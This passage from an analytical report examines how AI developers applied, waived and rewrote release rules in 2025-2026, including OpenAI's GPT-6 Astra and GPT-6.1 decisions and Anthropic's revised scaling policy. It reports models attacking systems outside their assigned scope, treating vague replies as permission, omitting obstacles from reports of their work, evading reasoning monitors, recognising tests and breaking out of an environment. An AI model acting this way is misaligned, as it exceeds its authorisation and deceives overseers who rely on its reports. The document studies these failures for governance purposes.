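This criterion was very easy to check, since the safety board had either approved the test or not. But the board's members couldn't object to a test they didn't know about, and Microsoft's engineers could evidently switch the model on without them. The public accounts don't show that anyone formally waived the rule. It failed because nobody had to show the board's approval before the launch.

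### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explained that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check.

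OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk with each model before a launch said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the good scores. The company launched the update and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. It began the rollback on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout.

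The good scores from users were poor evidence against the testers' doubts. People often enjoy flattery, so the model's flattery could itself have raised the scores. A reviewer shouldn't simply let good user scores offset a concern about manipulation.

OpenAI promised to formally consider behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and other metrics looked good. This would have given the GPT-4o testers a much stronger case, because their concerns would have counted even without numbers to support them. However, the promise didn't set a threshold for blocking a launch, say who would decide whether a concern was serious enough, or give testers a veto.

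### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had a written rule when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but people disagreed about what the rule meant. The model was the first that OpenAI had treated as having High ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching its Preparedness Framework and thereby a California law. The group said the framework required safeguards against a model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

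OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The model hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed with that reading. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, according to Fortune, which reported the dispute that month.

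OpenAI wasn't sure that the model had High cyber ability, so it cautiously assumed that it did. It was less cautious about autonomy, which it couldn't measure directly, and assumed that the model fell short. The second assumption may have been correct, since OpenAI had some evidence for it, and there is no public sign that the missing safeguards led to harm from this model. But OpenAI settled an ambiguity in its own rule during a release that the rule was supposed to govern, and chose the reading that allowed the release.

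The watchdog could object only after the launch, when it could read the system card. By then, accepting the criticism would have meant withdrawing a product. If OpenAI had written down its interpretation of the clause a few months earlier, both sides could have argued about it without a release at stake.

### Limited access for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was concerned about the model's skill at cyberattacks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks and didn't require the restriction, which was a judgement about this one model. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them.

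According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House later asked Anthropic not to widen access any further, apparently because officials feared that the model's cyber abilities would reach the wrong people. Anthropic had already chosen a limited release, so the request can't explain that decision, though it may have made the limits harder to relax.

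OpenAI, by contrast, put GPT-5.5 on general sale, although its ability was similar to that of Mythos Preview. On the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest set of cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent on average, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also only the second model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which it did in 2 of 10 attempts.

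Both choices could be defensible, because the scores measure what a model can do for a skilled tester, and whether a developer should sell the model also depends on how strong its filters are. Each company's decision depended heavily on its confidence in its own safeguards. Because there was no shared limit, a customer who couldn't get Mythos Preview could buy a model about as capable elsewhere, so the restriction probably protected people less than it would have if OpenAI had adopted it too. In June, Anthropic put the newer Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards.

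Outsiders know much less about Meta's decision. In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. Meta's 2025 framework bars the release of a model at its "high" risk level, but Zuckerberg's remark isn't enough to tell whether that rule caused the delay or whether engineers needed more time to fix an ordinary security fault.

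### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a written threshold changing what a developer did. The Critical level in OpenAI's framework also applies during development, so the company couldn't wait until launch to consider whether the model had reached it. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general goal.

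OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. This followed a precedent from June 2025, when OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more outside testing as its models neared the High threshold in biology. Later in August 2026, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure environments, and that it was moving safety research first.

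The evaluators then had to decide whether Astra was in fact Critical. It scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model could have seen some answers during training, so its staff built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used less computing effort. Experts also set it to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws. Based on all this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

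OpenAI announced this on 1 September, together with its judgement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model two days later. The threshold didn't stop the release, but it led OpenAI to delay parts of the work for several weeks and to restrict the finished product. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber functions. Other organisations that defend computer systems would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some of ordinary customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

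These were real drawbacks for a product that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI also wrote the standard the safeguards had to meet, ran most of the tests, and decided the result was good enough. Anyone who accepts the release as safe has to trust OpenAI's judgement on that final decision.

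Part of OpenAI's argument concerned what Astra might do without a malicious user. The company built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A model that couldn't solve its task honestly could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer rejected one of the model's proposed actions. Astra never used the weak spot that the testers had left for getting around the reviewer. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

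### The UK institute's result

AISI also tested Astra before its release, with a very different result. The institute gave the model security work inside a simulation and counted how often the model completed an attack on software outside its assignment. Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside them.

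| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attempts to break into decoy targets | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: completed attacks outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so the two organisations must have measured different things. If Astra had also attacked in 29.2 per cent of OpenAI's tests, the probability of seeing no attempt in even 20 tests would have been about 0.1 per cent (0.708²⁰).

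AISI's figure reflects skill as well as willingness, because it counts only completed attacks and leaves out those a model tried and failed. The institute later confirmed how much more skilled Astra was. It had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to breach. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it finished and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Better execution may therefore explain some of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent, but probably not all of it, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

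The models' instructions probably mattered too. In OpenAI's decoy and reviewer tests, Astra faced a clear temptation or an explicit refusal. In AISI's simulation, it often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra may respect a plain "no" better than its predecessor but still too readily treat a vague answer as permission. This matters in ordinary use because a customer can easily give an agent a long task and leave it to run without reading its questions.

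AISI ran these tests with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. The released product has them, along with monitoring that can stop a task, and OpenAI designed both to prevent this kind of behaviour. Most customers also never give an agent such tempting work. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore not the rate at which customers' agents attack other people's systems. If the safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 such attacks, about 0.3 per cent of runs would still end in one under the same conditions, and if they stopped 90, about 3 per cent would. AISI's tests don't show how many the safeguards would stop.

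AISI considers the simulation the main limitation because it adds to the doubt about the results. Models that recognise a test may behave unusually well, but they might also attack more freely in a simulation because nobody can get hurt. The institute concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra might attempt the same thing in a real setting.

The result is most useful for deciding how much to rely on each safeguard. OpenAI had argued for the release partly because it considered Astra well aligned, with classifiers and monitoring as further protection. If the model's own restraint is weaker than OpenAI's tests suggested, the company depends much more on its other safeguards, and AISI warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. Partners with access to the advanced cyber functions have more reason to worry than ordinary users because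 they work with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on AISI's alignment evaluation, so OpenAI had at least some of AISI's findings when it launched the model. AISI published its finding on out-of-scope attacks on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, in a post listed on its website. Customers who read OpenAI's claim about its most aligned model on 1 September could not read the full counterargument until almost four weeks later.

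### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI said that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by thezvi, tests by OpenAI's own researchers showed that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within what users had authorised, carrying on without asking and sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. GPT-6.1 was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused the week before.

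The new model was better at finishing difficult work, which may have contributed to the problem. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for a model stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. A model that has learned to keep going could well treat a missing permission as another obstacle. This explanation is a guess, since OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

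The decision shows that a review at OpenAI can stop a launch late in the process, but it is much weaker evidence that a rule made the company stop. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work. A bar can be a fixed limit, but Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which sounds more like a judgement. The capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework wouldn't have settled the question, because they concern what a model can do, not whether it reports its work honestly. The closest thing to a criterion fixed beforehand was OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, but that promise included no limit.

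Altman described the decision as routine. He told CNBC that OpenAI often builds a model, finds in testing that it falls short of the company's standards, improves it and releases it later, according to 杨, in *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标，没有IPO时间线，OpenAI不受Muse的威胁*. He added that the standards include being safe and staying under human control. Seven weeks later, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 as an example of how it was pacing its model releases to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, but they make the decision look rather different. If such refusals are normal, outsiders have heard about only one of many, and they can't tell how often a model with similar faults passed.

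Others suspected commercial reasons. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the Journal's article so that nobody would expect the new model at its annual developer conference, which was about to begin. He had no inside information, and his suspicion concerns the timing of the news. A company can withhold a model for safety reasons and still choose a convenient day to announce the delay.

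The faults would have annoyed customers, which is a stronger reason to suspect a commercial motive. A business that pays an agent to update its accounts doesn't want it to use unapproved services and then misdescribe what it did. thezvi summarises Altman as saying that the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI could protect its customers and its reputation with the same decision, so the case is little evidence of what it would do with a model that customers love but that endangers other people. OpenAI did release the GPT-4o update, which had been closer to that kind of conflict because users liked the behaviour that worried the testers.

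OpenAI did lose something by withholding GPT-6.1. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, and Reece thought the decision would disappoint people who had been tempted away by that model's price and quality. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base as GPT-6.1, so it didn't have to discard most of the work. A developer loses considerably less by withholding a small update than by withholding a new generation. When the new generation reached the Critical level in August, OpenAI delayed and restricted it, then released it in September.

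### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the launch as part of a fierce contest for business customers. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Refusing a second update in a row would have cost OpenAI far more than refusing the first.

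The new models still had a fault related to one of those that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety overview, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. Suppose an agent can't open one of five spreadsheets and summarizes the other four without mentioning the missing one. Its user may then rely on a total that is wrong. OpenAI treats this as a form of deception, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

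Other results had also worsened. The models were initially easier to jailbreak in some tests, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argued that if models increasingly notice tests, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He also credited OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far. This was the first time it had sold a model with High ability in AI self-improvement.

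A strict regression rule would have stopped GPT-6.2 too, because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users about obstacles. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 differently. The decline could have been smaller this time, or omitting an obstacle could be less harmful than giving a false account of what the agent did. GPT-6.2 also did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the alignment tests, whereas OpenAI had described GPT-6.1 as worse on alignment. But outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or OpenAI lowered the standard. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing both models' scores on the same tests, along with the limit it applied in September.

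## Exceptions, rewritten rules and the pressure of competitors

A company can quietly relax an unpublished standard, like the one GPT-6.1 missed. Relaxing a published one is more noticeable, but the company can still release a model that fails to meet it. In the invented example, where one attempt in ten gets past the filter and the limit is one in a hundred, the company has three ways to launch on the 15th.

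A waiver sets the limit aside openly and only once, so the limit still applies to the next model.

An exception clause lets the company exceed the limit without breaking any rule. Suppose the company wrote in the spring that the limit lapses if a rival sells a model that gives similar help with break-ins. If a rival launches such a model on the 12th, the company can release its own on the 15th. The clause also covers later models for as long as the rival's stays on sale.

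The company can also rewrite the rule. On the 14th it raises the limit from one in a hundred to one in five, and the model passes. Every later model with the same fault will pass too, and anyone reading the policy next year will see no sign of a failure unless they compare it with the old version. Reinterpreting the rule can have the same effect without changing the text, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

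NASA relied on waivers before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. The best-documented cases at AI developers are exception clauses and rewritten rules, which the companies often justify by pointing to their competitors.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The announcement, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), set four conditions. OpenAI would first:

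1. confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
2. acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
3. judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has made one. The judgement about overall risk is a much weaker condition, because OpenAI could easily meet it in the situation the clause covers. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, the same help from OpenAI adds little to the total risk.

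The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful attempts and the rival's stop 80. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 81 and still be more protective, although 19 attempts in 100 would succeed instead of one. If every developer had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

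One reasonable defence of the clause is that a filter protects few people if attackers can avoid it by switching to another model, but still blocks some legitimate work. This defence is strongest if the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can take them back. A rival that hosts its model might fix it within a month, but none of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its own safeguards when that happens.

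Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had used the clause, because the framework, as AI Lab Watch complained, sets no clear level of assurance against which to measure a reduction. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause, but the standard is so loose that it might never need one.

### A framework under revision

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company said the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Hugging Face incident had exposed one gap, which was that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated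 what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had apparently not published a new framework by the start of December. Its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't replace the old framework, which OpenAI calls "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI relied on the old framework for Astra in early September, about two weeks after saying it was out of date. At the end of September, it was still "working on a framework to codify" its new practice of writing safety cases for training runs.

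OpenAI has therefore changed its practice without changing its published rule. Most of the changes make its practice stricter, and rewriting the rule carefully takes time. But a company can drop a practice more easily than a written requirement. An employee who objects to a release in the meantime can cite either the 2025 text, which the company has called outdated, or a recent blog post, which isn't a policy. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether it will keep the clause about rivals.

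OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team that maintained the framework still exists. The 2023 version made OpenAI's Preparedness team responsible for the technical work, for maintaining the framework and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

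Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, so they may partly be arguing about whether those people still form a team. For exceptions, it matters more whether anyone sees them all together. The person responsible for cybersecurity might accept a weak filter because monitoring should catch any misuse, while someone else accepts a gap in the monitoring. Jain could notice this, but only if both decisions reach her in enough detail.

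### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would put a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or pause if it couldn't. The table shows how this promise and its exceptions changed, based on GovAI's account and Anthropic's own log of revisions.

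| Version | If Anthropic can't put adequate safeguards in place | How competitors affect the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It pauses | It may loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It pauses | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
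| 3.0, February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause, and explains the risk in a public report | It adopts the stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It states that it remains free to pause | No significant change |

In 2023, Anthropic could relax its rules only if a competitor was on the verge of causing a disaster. A year later, the competitor only had to be less careful than Anthropic. Anthropic said that if it relaxed its rules, it would make a strong case to the US government for regulation. Most of the exception was therefore in place before the company dropped the promise, but it was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

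Under Version 3.0, Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. Tougher measures, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor that has more effective safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost. That limit could easily excuse it from the most expensive safeguards. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, would allow it to do less in response to a careless rival.

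Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons for the change. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

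Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

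Another reason was that Anthropic had a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. The timing of version 3.0 suggests that this motive mattered in practice. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published its tentative finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold for automating AI research. Under the policy then in force, crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty. Anthropic may well have planned the rewrite long before, but it made the change just as the duty seemed likely to apply.

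Anthropic's own account contains good evidence that binding promises work. The old policy required safeguards before a model could launch. The company says this led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025 at a cost it judged reasonable. The promise worked at the one level where Anthropic had defined the safeguards in detail and could provide them alone.

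### What people who relied on the promise lost

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reviewed the change for GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use its exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even if that wasn't true. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company wouldn't follow.

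Williams and Freund also described drawbacks of the change. A company that has promised to pause damages its reputation if it releases a model without adequate safeguards, and may attract regulators. If a company instead publishes a report that admits to an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway, the reaction will probably be milder. A real pause could also have convinced governments that the danger was serious. The two also worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

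Some people objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. Anthropic had called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophes without adequate safeguards. People who relied on those words complained that the company had made the promise look more binding than it was and hadn't corrected their misunderstanding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the old commitment to pause as "implied", but some critics think it was stronger than that. Employees and customers have less reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise whether it broke its word, as the critics' view implies, or allowed a misunderstanding that suited it, as Karnofsky's view implies.

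The temptation that Williams and Freund saw in the old exception remains, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Under version 3.0, however, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies on this argument, which is a real improvement on the earlier footnote. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could easily have gone further, for example by requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

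### Does stopping alone increase the risk?

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's rewrite both draw on the argument that if a careful developer stops by itself, it loses ground to less careful ones and the total risk rises. On this argument, the careful developer should keep going, if necessary with weaker safeguards than it would like. The pauses of 2026 make it possible to test some of this.

OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its 11-day pause in September had a "real competitive cost". It gave no figure, and the harm looks bearable from outside. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of withholding GPT-6.1, and Anthropic was still a leading developer after its 19 days without Fable 5. But Anthropic's old promise could have meant waiting years for safeguards that nobody knew how to build. A developer that fell two years behind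 would lose most of its customers and many of its researchers, so the first step of the argument is probably right for long pauses and weak for short ones.

Careless companies may not gain what a careful one loses. A customer who was unhappy with OpenAI in September could have bought Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, which had also slowed down. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. OpenAI has complained that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. But a company that doesn't know its rivals' standards can't be confident that they are worse. Every developer can also regard itself as the careful one, since it knows its own precautions in detail and hears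 only about its rivals' failures.

Whether total risk rises depends on the kind of risk. If one developer refuses to help a criminal with a break-in and another sells a model that will, the criminal uses the second, so the first developer's restraint achieves little. Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview had this weakness once customers could buy GPT-5.5. The criminal's switch leaves total risk unchanged, but risk rises if the careful developer's ordinary customers also move to the careless one and give it money to build more dangerous models.

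Accidents inside a company work differently, because each additional developer adds its own risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of a model, with serious consequences. The chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If one developer stops, it falls to about 2 per cent. To bring the total back to 3 per cent, the chance at each of the other two would have to rise to about 1.5 per cent. That could happen if they rushed to win the first developer's customers, but anyone making the competitive argument has to show that it would. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and a rival's release would not have made them less dangerous.

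Anthropic also argues that a company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. This seems partly right, since researchers can't find the faults of the newest models by studying old ones. But a pause of a few weeks doesn't have this effect, and OpenAI used part of its pause to work on safety and security. The competitive argument is therefore a good reason for rules that apply to everyone. It supports weaker safeguards against misuse in a few cases, but gives very little support to weaker controls on a developer's own models.

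### Proposals for a shared limit

If every developer had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind the others by stopping. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed such a limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a level of ability that none will exceed until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's newest models are getting better at evading the current monitors.

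He would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Altman and Brockman also favour. OpenAI reports it as a logarithm, and lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, and a score of 0.76 means about 2.1 options. Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the score fell.

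| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw, or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't yet name |

The step from 0.76 to the last range is about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It could come quickly, because Pachocki thinks AI systems might produce a wave of pretraining improvements as early as 2027. Its effects could also be larger, since no model can predict text perfectly and small gains may matter more as the score approaches its unknown minimum.

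Unlike most stop-ship criteria, a limit on pretraining applies before anyone has promised the model to customers. Executives who have to stop then lose less than they would a week before a launch, so they have less reason to look for an exception. A limit based on perplexity would also still work if developers needed less and less computing power to train an equally capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone at METR, posting as Tenobrus, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than a limit on computing power for this reason. Mowshowitz also called it a good candidate for one of several measures and thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores despite the real downside for the company.

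Microsoft's head of AI shared Pachocki's concern about comparing laboratories' scores, and researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Comparability matters much more here than accuracy, because a model can be dangerous without being right about everything. Developers would need a common test text that none of them had trained on, since a model scores better on text it has seen before. A developer close to the limit would also have a reason to make its model look worse on the test.

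Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed more generally that shared standards should limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, and that developers could raise the limits as safety techniques became more trustworthy. They want the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They published this a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented proposals for laws on the pace of development, so the leaders of two competing companies now say they want some common restraint.

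OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Without enforcement, each developer would still worry that another might secretly exceed them, and would probably want a clause releasing it from the limits if that happened. The shared rule would then have the same exception as OpenAI's own rule.

### Keeping an exception from emptying the rule

No company can foresee every case, so a release rule without any exceptions would probably not last long. A careful company can still make exceptions rare and temporary. In the invented case, an acceptable waiver might read:

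"The company may release this model to the public even though one attempt in ten succeeds, above the limit of one in a hundred. Hospitals need its new security tools to stop an attack already under way, and a limited release would not reach them in time. The chair of the board's safety committee has approved this waiver. It ends on the 18th of the following month, when the company will withdraw the model unless a retrained version has passed the test. The company will publish this decision on the day of the launch."

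The written reason for a waiver has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be false. If a waiver is granted because of an attack on hospitals, the reason no longer holds once the attack ends. A reason like "competitive conditions" would never clearly stop being true. A company that wants to cite a rival should have to name the rival's model, show what dangerous help it gives, and repeat the comparison when the rival changes that model.

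Whoever approves a waiver should be someone whose pay and targets don't depend on the launch. Altman had the final say on releases under OpenAI's 2025 framework and is responsible for the company's revenue, so his signature on a waiver would add little to the product team's. Anthropic comes closer to what a waiver needs by requiring approval from its board and trust when it relies on comparisons with competitors, although most directors still have an interest in the company's success.

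An expiry date on a waiver forces someone to make the decision again. NASA's managers had to renew their waiver before every flight and did so six times, so a date alone isn't enough. The company could require a more senior approver for each renewal and allow no more than two. It should also count its waivers across all models, because five exceptions can each look reasonable even when together they mean the company no longer applies its limit.

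Publishing each exception lets customers and other developers judge the reason for it, and makes the company less likely to invent one. The company can leave out details that could help attackers, such as the wording that gets past the filter, and still publish the failure rate, the limit and the approver. OpenAI promises public acknowledgement in its clause about rivals, and the company could extend that promise to every exception.

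Rule changes need notice, because otherwise a company can avoid all of these conditions by amending the rule. METR lists procedures for updating a policy among the elements that developers' policies have in common, and Anthropic publishes its old versions with the changes marked. But readers usually learn of a change only once it applies. In May 2025, when Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards, it also narrowed the matching security standard to exclude a wider group of insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but with notice, outsiders could have said whether they agreed before it took effect.

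A company could promise that any loosening of a release rule will take effect 90 days after publication and won't apply to a model already under review. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would then have taken effect on 25 May 2026, and Anthropic would have had to assess Claude Mythos Preview in April under the old policy, including the promise to pause. A company could still tighten a rule immediately. If it found a rule was plainly wrong, it could use a waiver with a name and an expiry date during the 90 days.

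Strict conditions like these may encourage companies to set looser limits so that they never need an exception. Williams and Freund's preference for honest commitments suggests that this wouldn't be entirely bad. If a company will release a model that fails one time in twenty, its customers are better off reading a limit of one in twenty than a limit of one in a hundred with an exception in a footnote.

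## What laws, regulators and outside evaluators can enforce

A company that promises to limit its waivers, or to give notice before it loosens a rule, can break that promise. Whether it faces consequences depends mostly on people outside the company. A few of them can keep a model off the market, but most can only hold a developer to rules it wrote itself or publish what they find.

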